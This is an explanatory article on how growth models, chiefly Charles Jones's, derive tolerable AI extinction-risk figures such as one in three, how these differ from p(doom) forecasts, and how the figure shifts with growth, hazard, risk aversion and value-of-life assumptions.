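# Tolerable AI extinction-risk figures: how growth models produce them and how public debate quotes them

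## What a tolerable-risk figure says

Several economists have used growth models to calculate how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept for the wealth that artificial intelligence (AI) might bring. The best-known answer comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University. Jones found that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking if AI raises growth to 10% a year, each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, and well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption.

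Few people who repeat the result state all four of its conditions. Jones himself shortened it to "Log utility: Willing to take a 33% risk!" on a slide for Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, though the same slide went on to list much lower figures for more cautious societies. In June 2026, when word spread that he was joining the AI company Anthropic, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) posted a sentence from the paper that included log utility but not the growth rate or the yearly risk. Within a week, the Ukrainian outlet Focus ran a headline about an "acceptable" 33% probability of human extinction, with none of the conditions (Kovalenko, 2026).

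Jones's one in three is a *tolerable-risk figure*, a model's result for how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for a stated benefit. Readers can easily mistake it for a forecast of how likely extinction is.

### How likely, and how much is worth risking

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation kills 5 in every 100 people who undergo it. The patient has a tumour that will be fatal within two years, and would have the operation even if it killed 40 in 100. Someone with a stiff shoulder would refuse an operation that killed 1 in 100. The surgeon's 5% is the operation's death rate, whereas the risk each patient would accept depends on what they stand to gain and lose. A newspaper that reported a "40% death rate" because the first patient would accept that risk would be wrong about the operation, even if it quoted the patient accurately.

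In the AI debate, the equivalent of the surgeon's number is called *p(doom)*, a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios collected several in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than extinction.

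Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% to nearly the same question. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses fast.

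All of these figures are estimates of how dangerous AI is, not of how much danger would be acceptable. Axios comes close to the second question when it adds that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A tolerable-risk figure is an attempt to replace such a remark with a calculation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still agree with him about how dangerous the technology is.

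Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, separate the two questions more carefully than most. They first list published estimates of the danger, from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). They list Hinton at 50%, well above the range in Axios, so even one person's p(doom) needs a date and a source. Because the estimates vary so widely, they ask what maximum probability of doom a well-meaning decision-maker would tolerate for faster growth, and how much that decision-maker would pay to remove the risk, rather than making a prediction of their own.

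Deciding whether to go ahead requires both the largest risk worth taking and an estimate of the real risk. In the second of Jones's two models, the largest risk worth taking is 35% under nearly logarithmic well-being and 1.9% under a much more cautious assumption. Someone who believes the real risk is 5% should therefore go ahead under the first assumption and refuse under the second.

Part of the confusion is understandable, because Jones's first model takes an estimate of danger as an assumption. This is the *yearly hazard* (δ), the chance of extinction in each year that advanced AI is used. Jones tried 1% and 2%, and described both values as "completely made up". At 1%, the tolerable total risk is one in three. At 2%, it is zero, because the danger is too high for the growth on offer and the best choice is never to switch the AI on. So in this model a more dangerous technology lowers the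 tolerable figure, whereas it would raise a p(doom).

### What goes into the calculation

Each of these models has a *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises total expected welfare, which is everyone's well-being added up over time, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the real decision, and that these people may be unusually willing to gamble. Jones's planner, unlike many people, considers the death of a tenth of the population exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everybody dies.

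To weigh extinction against growth, the planner needs to measure both on one scale. Jones sets the well-being of the dead at zero, though he notes that any other number would do. The comparison depends on how far above that number an ordinary year of life is valued, because extinction takes away that difference.

Economists estimate how much people value a lower risk of death from what they pay for safety. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the method. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. That sum is the *value of a statistical life*. It adds up small payments for small reductions in risk, so it is neither the price of a particular person's life nor the amount someone would pay to escape certain death.

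Jones starts from the same $10 million and applies it to a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000. He puts average consumption per person in the United States at about $40,000 a year. Dividing $250,000 by $40,000 gives 6.25, which he rounds to 6. This is the *value of a year of life* (v), measured in years of consumption per person. A year of life is worth more than everything a person consumes in it because the $250,000 is measured in the last dollars they spend, which buy things they could easily do without. The first few thousand dollars keep them fed and housed, so they are worth far more to them than the same number of last dollars.

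The 6 is less certain than it looks. The US Department of Transportation puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025 in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). Jones's division would give $355,000 a year. Consumption in dollars has also risen, so v need not have risen in proportion, but any rise in v lowers the risk the planner will accept. The environmental agency also applies its values to changes in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, while the growth models apply the same kind of price to a gamble with everyone's life.

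Next comes the *utility function*, the formula that turns a level of consumption into a level of well-being. The models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner share a standard family of formulas, in which one number, *risk aversion* (γ), sets how fast extra consumption loses value. With today's consumption c set to 1, and with v at 6, Jones's versions for the two cases that matter most are:

- γ = 1: u(c) = 6 + log c, where log is the natural logarithm
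- γ = 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c

The constants 6 and 7 make a year of life today score 6 in both formulas. After that, the formulas give different scores.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Well-being at γ = 1 | Well-being at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7.39 | 6.75 |
| 8 | 8.08 | 6.88 |
| without limit | without limit | 7.00 |

At γ = 1, or *log utility*, each doubling adds 0.69 to well-being, whether a person goes from $40,000 a year to $80,000 or from $4 million to $8 million, and well-being has no upper limit. At γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third about 0.13, so well-being approaches 7 but can't exceed it. This is *bounded utility*, which applies in these models whenever γ is above 1. Jones explains it by saying that we don't need a fourth flat-screen television; we need more years to enjoy what we already have. Growiec and Prettner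 prefer a γ above 1 because, they say, most estimates of individual risk aversion are in that range.

The *discount rate* is the rate at which a model reduces the weight of welfare the later it occurs. At 1% a year, a steady level of well-being that lasts forever counts for as much as 100 undiscounted years of it; at 5%, it counts for as much as 20. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2% to 5%. The rate has no effect on the result in Jones's first model, because its simple set-up spreads the gain from growth and the loss from extinction over the same future, so discounting reduces both in proportion. In his second model the rate stays in the formula, and if AI brings wealth but does not lengthen lives, a planner with bounded utility who barely discounts the future will accept almost no extinction risk.

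A modeller can combine the growth gain and the extinction risk in two ways. In Jones's first model, the planner chooses how long to run the AI, and each year of use adds growth and carries a risk of extinction. The resulting figure is the *optimal cumulative risk*, the total risk the planner takes by stopping at the best time. The one-in-three figure is of this kind. In the second model, the planner makes a single choice to adopt or refuse AI, and the figure is the *risk cutoff* (δ*), the largest one-time extinction risk at which adopting AI is no worse than refusing it.

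The table is enough to calculate the tolerable risk in a simplified version of the single gamble, without any estimate of how dangerous AI is. In this version, AI either doubles everyone's consumption immediately and permanently or kills everyone, and without AI consumption stays where it is. Refusing the gamble is worth 6 a year. Under log utility, accepting it is worth 6.69 multiplied by the chance of survival, so the two options are equal when the risk of extinction is 10.4%. At γ = 2, accepting is worth 6.5 multiplied by the chance of survival, and the cutoff falls to 7.7%.

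### The paper and its aim

Jones presented the result on 26 May 2023 in an online lecture for Markus' Academy, a series at Princeton. The lecture's written summary already includes the one-in-three figure and mentions both the planner and the log utility. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated the working paper in November 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), in December 2024. Earlier quotations of the result therefore come from the lecture, a draft or the working paper.

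The abstract of the published version does not include the one-in-three figure. It ends with questions about the conditions under which we should continue the rapid progress of AI or stop it. In the working paper, Jones writes that the goal is "not to provide an exact answer", since the answer depends on quantities that nobody can measure precisely. He built simple models to see which assumptions change the result, and the shape of the utility function changed it most. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a May 2024 article from Stanford's business school for a general audience, Jones cautioned that none of his results were predictive or prescriptive.

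## Reworking the one-in-three result

Anyone with a calculator can repeat the one-in-three result. In Jones's first model, the planner's only decision is how many years (T) to run the AI. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, so after T years it is exp(gT) times today's level, where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Humanity is still alive by then with probability exp(−δT), where δ is the yearly hazard. The planner chooses the T that makes this product as large as possible:

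chance of survival × well-being = exp(−δT) × u(c)

Jones also multiplies by the size of the population, which drops out of the choice just as the discount rate does.

### When the planner stops

In the first year of use, 10% growth gives everyone 10% more to consume in that year and every later one, but a 1% hazard gives everyone a 1% chance of losing all those years. Each year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, for every year at stake. The 10% gain is larger than the 6% loss, so the planner switches the AI on.

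Each further year of use brings the same 10%, but the cost climbs, because a year of life is worth more to richer people. Once it is worth ten years of consumption at their new, higher level, the danger costs 1% × 10, or 10%, and the planner stops. The rule is therefore to run the AI until

v(c) = g/δ

Calculus gives the same rule. Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c), where u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. Jones defines v(c) as u(c) divided by c × u′(c), so dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) yields the rule. Under log utility, c × u′(c) equals 1, so v equals well-being itself, 6 + log c.

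The rest is arithmetic:

1. The ratio g/δ is 0.10/0.01 = 10, so v may rise from 6 to 10.
2. Since v = 6 + log c, log c must rise by 4.
3. Consumption therefore rises by a factor of exp(4), or about 55.
4. At 10% a year this takes 4/0.10 = 40 years.
5. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − exp(−0.01 × 40) = 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%.

Jones compounds growth continuously, so a reader who compounds it once a year, multiplying by 1.1 forty times, will get 45 instead of 55. Both methods give a risk of 33%.

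A 55-fold rise takes average consumption from $40,000 a year to about $2.2 million. Jones compares this rise with the roughly 18-fold growth in American GDP per person since 1870, and with the roughly 50-fold gap in living standards between the United States today and the least developed countries. The planner accepts a one-third chance of ending humanity for a two-thirds chance of a rise about as large as that gap, from a far higher starting point.

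At a hazard of 2%, the expected loss from the first year of use is 2% × 6, or 12%, and the gain is only 10%, so the planner never starts. Jones made up both hazard values, but he wrote that the uncertainty about the true value surely includes both. So within a range he considers plausible, the tolerable risk under log utility could be one-third or zero.

These numbers have not changed since Jones first presented them. He already used the 40 years and the factor of 55 behind the one-in-three result in his 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, and the table of results in his September 2023 draft is identical to the one in the November working paper. Between those two versions, he changed "for 40 years" to "for the equivalent of 40 years" in a sentence about how long the AI had run. The journal version's abstract matches the working paper's except for an added comma and the spelling of AI, and Jones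 still gave 33% when he cited the journal version in talks in 2025.

### The best risk and the largest acceptable one

The 33% is the risk that comes with the best stopping time. The planner would accept more than 33% if the alternative were no AI at all. The table below, calculated from Jones's assumptions, shows what happens if the planner has to run the AI for a fixed number of years.

| Years of AI use | Consumption (today = 1) | Well-being if humanity survives | Chance of extinction | Expected well-being |
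|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.0 | 0% | 6.00 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10% | 6.33 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 18% | 6.55 |
| 40 | 55 | 10.0 | 33% | 6.70 |
| 60 | 403 | 12.0 | 45% | 6.59 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 14.0 | 55% | 6.29 |
| 95 | 13,360 | 15.5 | 61% | 5.99 |

Expected well-being peaks at 40 years of AI, then falls slowly, dropping below 6, the value of refusing AI, only just before year 95. Given a choice between 94 years of AI and none, this planner would take the 94 years and accept a 61% risk of extinction.

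The peak is also rather flat. Twenty years of AI bring almost four-fifths of the expected gain from forty years, with an extinction risk of 18% instead of 33%. A planner slightly more cautious than the model assumes, or slightly less sure of the inputs, could accept the smaller gain in exchange for the lower risk.

The planner would tolerate a higher risk if the same 55-fold rise in consumption came as a single gamble, with a one-time risk of extinction and no choice of stopping time. Refusing is worth 6 and winning is worth 10, so the planner accepts as long as 10 × (1 − risk) is at least 6, which allows a risk of up to 40%. At 40%, expected well-being is the same as without AI, whereas at the optimal 33% it is 12% higher.

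Jones's own slides blur this difference. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the slides for an October 2025 talk, Jones (2025) described an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a small, one-time chance of killing everyone, and asked what risk the audience would take. The next slide gave 33% as the answer under log utility. His August 2025 slides on safety spending have the same question and answer. But the 33% comes from his first model, where the planner decides when to stop. His other model covers a one-time risk and gives 35%, so the mix-up hardly matters at these settings.

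If the yearly hazard were 2%, the optimal cumulative risk would be zero, but the limit for a one-time, 55-fold gain would still be 40%, because that calculation doesn't use the yearly hazard.

### Changing one input at a time

Under log utility, the five steps above collapse into one formula. The planner runs the AI for T = 1/δ − v/g years, where v is today's value of a year of life. Multiplying by δ and converting to a probability gives

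total risk = 1 − exp(−(1 − vδ/g))

whenever vδ is smaller than g, and zero otherwise. Jones printed results for hazards of 1% and 2% only. The other rows in this table are calculations from his model, and each changes a single input from the standard case of a 1% hazard, 10% growth and a value of life of 6.

| Input changed | Value | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard case) | – | 40 | 33% |
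| Yearly hazard (δ) | 0.5% | 140 | 50% |
| | 1.5% | 7 | 10% |
| | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Growth with AI (g) | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| | 20% | 70 | 50% |
| Value of a year of life (v) | 5 | 50 | 39% |
| | 8 | 20 | 18% |
| | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The tolerable risk depends only on vδ/g, the expected loss from the first year of AI divided by that year's benefit. In the standard case this ratio is 0.6. Halving the hazard or doubling the growth rate lowers it to 0.3, which is why 50% appears twice. Once the ratio reaches 1, the tolerable risk is zero. With 10% growth and a value of life of 6, this happens at a hazard of 1.67% a year, two-thirds of a percentage point above the standard case. Nobody can measure the yearly chance that a future technology kills everyone that precisely.

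Small changes also affect the result. Jones rounded the value of a year of life from 6.25 to 6. Without that rounding, the one-in-three result would be 31%.

In the hazard rows, the total risk of extinction rises from a third to a half even though the yearly hazard falls from 1% to 0.5%, because the planner responds to the lower danger by running the AI three and a half times as long. In both cases, the planner stops 60 years before the average time to extinction, which is 100 years at a 1% hazard and 200 years at 0.5%. At 0.1%, the average is 1,000 years, the AI runs for 940, and the total risk is 61%. As the hazard shrinks, the total risk approaches 63%, which is the chance that a disaster with a constant yearly probability strikes before its average waiting time is over.

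Despite the extra risk, the planner is better off at a 0.5% hazard, where expected well-being is 9.9, than at 1%, where it is 6.7. After 140 years of growth at 10%, each person consumes 1.2 million times as much as an American does today, or about $48 billion a year. Under log utility, the last doubling of consumption adds as much well-being as the first, so the planner keeps going. A tolerable-risk figure of 50% or 60% from this model may therefore come from assuming that AI is quite safe.

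Jones's value of life, v = 6, describes an average American. He points out that poor people would accept more risk than rich people because extra consumption matters more to them. In the Stanford business school article, he suggested that poorer countries might accept more AI risk than the United States for this reason. Under his log formula, someone who consumes $4,000 a year, a tenth of the American average, has a v of 3.7 and a tolerable risk of 47%. For someone who consumes $160,000, v is 7.4 and the tolerable risk is 23%. Someone who consumes $2.2 million would want no AI at all on these terms. Extinction would kill all three, so no choice of stopping time could settle their disagreement, which a single figure for society doesn't show.

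### What the model simplifies

Jones describes the model as essentially static. All the growth and danger come at the moment of decision, and if humanity survives, people consume 55 times as much from then on. T measures how intensively society uses the AI, so "the equivalent of 40 years" is the better phrase.

This shortcut does not change the 33% figure. If growth and danger arrive year by year, each extra year of use still raises consumption permanently by 10% and carries a 1% risk of losing the remaining future. The planner therefore compares the same two quantities and stops after the same 40 years. The 40% limit for a single gamble is more sensitive to timing. If people face the whole risk on the first day but have to wait 40 years for the full 55-fold gain, a discount rate of 1% a year lowers the limit to about 35%.

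The model also has no growth without AI. If the planner refuses AI, consumption stays at today's level forever, although American living standards have risen by about 2% a year for 150 years. Adding that ordinary growth to the year-by-year version changes the answer a great deal, because a year of AI then brings only 8% more than the economy would have achieved anyway, and extinction destroys more by cutting off a richer future.

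At a discount rate of 2% a year, the prospect of steady 2% growth is worth 1 on the well-being scale, so the planner has 7 to lose today instead of 6. The first year of AI brings an expected loss of 1% × 7, or 7%, and a gain of 8%, so it is barely worthwhile. After ten years the expected loss has risen to 8%, and the planner stops with a total risk of 10%. At a discount rate of 1%, the prospect of ordinary growth is worth 2, the first year's expected loss equals its gain, and the planner never starts. (These calculations also extend Jones's model and are not results he published.) The one-in-three figure quoted from this model therefore depends on the assumption that the world would stagnate without AI. Jones's one-time-risk model includes ordinary growth and still gives 35% under nearly logarithmic utility, but in that model society faces the danger only once and keeps the faster growth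 forever.

The model also makes stopping unrealistically easy, because the danger ends and the wealth remains once the planner switches the AI off. An economy that AI had made 55 times richer might well depend on AI to keep running, in which case the planner could never safely switch it off. The model also doesn't let the planner make the AI safer before using it. Jones acknowledges that spending on safety might lower the risk and that it may be best to wait until it has. His calculation would then apply to the remaining risk.

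### Is 10% growth plausible?

With a 1% hazard and a value of life of 6, AI has to bring growth of more than 6% a year before the planner will accept any risk. Jones knew that 10% growth was very high and chose it to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He calculated that, in a standard growth model, 10% growth would require the number of researchers, human or artificial, to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

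Most forecasters expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public about the American economy. The median forecast in each group was growth of 2.5% a year. The survey also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. The median for AI experts was 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

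All these rates are below 6%, so each gives a tolerable risk of zero at Jones's 1% hazard. The comparison slightly favors AI, because the survey covered growth of the whole economy, which includes population growth, while the model uses growth per person. Over 25 years, an economy becomes 2.4 times as large at 3.5% growth and 11 times as large at 10%.

Slow growth can still produce a high figure. At 4% growth and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the formula gives a total risk of 57% over 850 years of AI. The forecasts rule out the one-in-three figure only if one keeps Jones's other inputs.

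Some economists do expect growth in his range or above it. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which puts the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. They also cite a scenario by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. At 18% growth, the model's tolerable risk is 49%.

Jones's own later work covers nearly the whole range. In his October 2025 talk, he raised the possibility that AI is the latest in a line of great inventions, such as electricity and semiconductors, that have kept growth at 2% without raising it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulated future growth with a model fitted to American data on past automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry,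 growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060, which a model with a constant growth rate can't represent.

The first simulation is so slow because of weak links. Production requires many different tasks, and the ones people still do limit total output, however well machines perform the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may bring the dangers forward even as they delay the benefits, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, long before AI has automated enough of the economy to speed up growth. In the simple model, the 10% growth and the 1% hazard start at the same time. If the hazard came first, each early year of AI would bring a 6% loss and a much smaller gain, and the planner would have to decide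 whether the later growth was worth those early losses.

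## Replacing log utility and adding longer lives

If γ rises from 1 to 2 and every other input stays the same, the one-in-three figure falls to 4%. In Jones's second model, nearly the same change lowers the tolerable risk from 35% to 4.9%, but if AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises to 29%.

### A ceiling on well-being

The stopping rule from the first model still applies at γ = 2. The planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ, or ten, years of consumption. Well-being is now 7 − 1/c, and a little more consumption adds to it at the rate u′(c) = 1/c². Dividing well-being by c × u′(c) gives

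v(c) = 7c − 1

This equals 6 at today's consumption, as it should. The rest takes three steps:

1. For v to reach 10, 7c must reach 11, so consumption rises to 11/7, or 1.57 times today's level.
2. At 10% growth this takes log(1.57)/0.10 = 4.5 years.
3. The chance of extinction over 4.5 years is 1 − exp(−0.045), or 4.4%.

When γ = 3, v = 6.5c² − 0.5. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 27%, which takes 2.4 years and involves a risk of 2.4%.

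The planner stops so early because well-being is already close to its ceiling. At 1.57 times today's consumption it is 6.36 out of a possible 7, so all further growth can add at most 0.64. Another year of AI still carries a 1% risk of losing the whole 6.36. Forty years of AI, the best choice under log utility, would give this planner a 67% chance of a well-being just under 7. Expected well-being would then be 4.7, compared with 6 without any AI. This planner would choose a run of AI over none at all only if it lasted no more than about ten years, which carries a total risk of just under 10%.

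Jones published results for γ of 1, 2 and 3. The other rows below extend his calculation using the same 1% hazard and 10% growth.

| γ | Consumption when the planner stops (today = 1) | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or less | no limit | never stops | approaches 100% |
| 0.97 | 195 | 53 | 41% |
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 22 | 20% |
| 1.25 | 3.8 | 13 | 13% |
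| 1.5 | 2.3 | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2% |

Most of the fall in tolerable risk happens just above γ = 1. Raising γ from 1 to 1.25 lowers tolerable risk by 20 percentage points, while raising it from 2 to 3 lowers it by only two. When γ is 0.9 or below, the planner never switches the AI off, because growth raises well-being fast enough to make up for the falling chance of survival, so extinction eventually becomes certain. The results therefore depend heavily on whether people's actual risk aversion is a little below 1, a little above it, or around 2.

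### Estimates of risk aversion

Growiec and Prettner justified a γ above 1 by saying that most estimates of individual risk aversion are in that range. That is true for some of the behaviours economists study but not for others.

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, inferred γ from how people's working hours respond to wages. When a wage rises by 1%, an hour of work buys 1% more. But the worker is also richer, so each extra purchase is worth about γ% less to them, and the reward for working another hour changes by roughly (1 − γ)%. If γ were far above 1, people would cut their hours sharply when their wages rose.

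From 33 sets of labor supply estimates, Chetty calculated a mean γ of 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78. These figures assume that working more does not itself make people want to consume more. Allowing for as much of that effect as the data permit raises the mean to 0.97. For γ to exceed 2, higher wages would have to reduce working hours by more than they do in any of the 33 sets.

In Jones's first model, the tolerable extinction risk varies widely across Chetty's range of estimates for relative risk aversion. The planner never stops using AI when the coefficient is 0.71, accepts a 41% risk of extinction when it is 0.97, and accepts about 5% when it is 1.78.

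Chetty noted that studies of investments and insurance suggest much higher values of γ than the labour data allow, and took the conflict as further evidence that expected-utility theory explains many risky choices poorly. This is also a difficulty for the growth models, whose planner maximises expected utility. If no single γ describes how people both work and insure themselves, it is unclear which one the planner should use for a gamble on extinction.

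*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) finds the same split in a much larger collection of results, 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how people's spending moves with the returns on their savings. Researchers are less likely to publish estimates that are statistically weak or have the wrong sign, which pushes the published average up. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues put mean risk aversion at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

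The working-paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, warns against reading a mean of 1 as support for log utility. In the standard formulas, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how unwilling they are to move spending from one year to another. Log utility sets both to 1. Havranek's earlier meta-analysis of how readily people shift spending between years implies a γ of about 3. The 92 studies use more flexible formulas that separate the two traits, so a risk aversion of 1 in those studies does not imply that log utility describes people well.

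### The value of life and income

In Jones's models, γ also determines how quickly a year of life gains value as people get richer. Economists have measured a similar quantity, the *income elasticity* of the value of a statistical life, which is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%.

Each γ implies an elasticity. In dollars, a year of life is worth v × c, which equals u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by 1/v % and u′(c) falls by γ%, so the dollar value rises by about

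γ + 1/v %

When v is 6, log utility implies an elasticity of 1.17 and γ = 2 implies 2.17. In *The Value of a Statistical Life*, Kaplow (2005) pointed out that high risk aversion generally requires an equally high elasticity, and noted that estimates from labour and product markets were only 0.5 to 0.6.

Later estimates are mostly higher, but few are close to 2. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analysed 953 labour-market estimates of the value of life and found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 in other countries. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* draws on 3,870 estimates from 49 countries and puts the elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5, with most results at or slightly above 1. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises using 1, with 0.5 as a check for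 rich countries.

These results fit log utility much better than γ = 2. Taken literally, they imply a γ below 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, a year of life is worth six years of consumption however rich people become. That value never reaches the ten years at which the planner would stop the AI, so the AI runs until it kills everyone.

Most of this evidence compares richer and poorer people or countries, whereas the planner wants to know what happens when one society grows richer. The few studies that follow a population over time give different elasticities. The OECD review cites work by Costa and Kahn on American wages from 1940 to 1980, which implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 2. In Jones's model, that corresponds to a γ of 1.3 to 1.8 and a tolerable risk of roughly 10% to 5%. Two identical surveys in China, eleven years apart, imply an elasticity of 3, though people may also have grown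 more concerned about safety for reasons unrelated to income. Data from Taiwan gave 2 to 5, but only 0.65 to 0.91 once the researchers accounted for workers choosing their own mix of pay and danger. A pair of Czech surveys gave 0.77.

The formula for γ = 2 also has a problem at low incomes. Well-being, 7 − 1/c, is zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, and negative below that. Jones sets the well-being of the dead at zero, so the formula implies that living on less than this is worse than being dead. The threshold is about $11,000 a year at γ = 3 and about $100 under log utility. But people in poor countries clearly do value their lives. Viscusi and Masterman put the average value of a statistical life in lower-middle-income countries at $420,000.

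None of this establishes log utility at the incomes that matter for the one-in-three figure. Income per person in Viscusi and Masterman's sample of countries ranges from $1,440 to $84,630. This 59-fold range is slightly wider than the 55-fold rise in Jones's model, but it ends close to where the model begins. With log utility, the planner stops when average consumption is $2.2 million. No country has ever been that rich, and the few individuals who are very rich are poor evidence because they can hire people much poorer than themselves. Even among existing countries, the OECD warns that extending its estimates is most uncertain for the richest and the poorest.

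The tolerable risk depends heavily on how utility behaves at incomes nobody has observed. Suppose log utility holds up to four times today's consumption, or $160,000 a person, and γ is 2 beyond that. Nobody could use the national averages in the sample to tell this planner from one with log utility throughout. But this planner stops after 17 years, when consumption is 5.2 times today's level, and the tolerable risk is 15% instead of 33%.

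The γ = 2 result needs less extrapolation, because the planner stops at about $63,000 a person. But most of the evidence on the value of life near today's incomes is against a γ as high as 2. Log utility therefore fits the data fairly well over the range of incomes where economists have tested it, and the one-in-three figure depends mostly on incomes outside that range.

### One gamble, with ordinary growth as the alternative

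The case for bounded utility therefore depends less on measurement than on what log utility implies at extreme wealth. These implications are clear in Jones's second model, where AI can make people infinitely rich.

Here society faces the whole risk, δ, on the day it adopts AI. (Jones uses the same symbol for this one-time risk as for the yearly hazard.) Survivors keep the faster growth forever, and a society that refuses AI still grows at 2% a year. The planner compares total expected welfare with and without AI, and the two are equal at the risk cutoff:

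δ* = 1 − (total welfare without AI)/(total welfare with AI)

Jones weights future years using a combined rate, r, which equals the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births lower r because they add people whose well-being counts, and deaths raise it. He sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1% and the death rate at 1%, so r is 2%.

At γ = 2, the constant 7 in the well-being formula adds up to 7/r over an endless future. The term 1/c, which is the shortfall from the ceiling, starts at 1 and shrinks at the growth rate g, so it adds up to 1/(r + g). Total welfare per person alive today is therefore

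7/r − 1/(r + g)

Without AI, g is 2% and the total is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, g is 10% and the total is 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

At γ = 3 the cutoff is 1.9%. Jones's formula for this model requires a γ above 1, so he used γ = 1.01 for the log case and found a cutoff of 35%. These results are close to the first model's 4%, 2% and 33%, but partly by coincidence, because the two models combine growth and danger very differently.

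Jones then replaced the 10% growth with an immediate *singularity*, in which consumption becomes infinite on the first day. At γ = 2, this raises total welfare from 341.7 to its ceiling of 350, but the cutoff rises only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

That 7.1% is half of one-seventh. People's well-being today is 6 out of a possible 7, so infinite wealth could add only the remaining seventh. Ordinary growth would eventually close the same gap, and at these discount rates it delivers half of the benefit without any AI. At γ = 3, the cutoff for infinite wealth is 2.6%.

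The result is very different near log utility, where the cutoff for a singularity is 93% at γ = 1.01. Well-being still has a ceiling, but it is 106, nearly 18 times today's level of 6. Getting halfway from 6 to 106 would require consumption to double a hundred times, to about 10³⁰ times today's level. At γ = 1 or below there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this unappealing and notes that a large economic literature concentrates on γ above 1.

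This is a reasonable objection to log utility, but it doesn't show that γ is 2. A planner's utility could be logarithmic over the next few doublings of consumption and reach a ceiling only at much higher levels. That planner would accept a large risk for a large rise in consumption, but not a 99% risk for an infinite rise.

### Why longer lives count for so much

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore let AI halve the death rate in his model, from 1% to 0.5% a year. The model assumes the same death rate at every age, so life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200.

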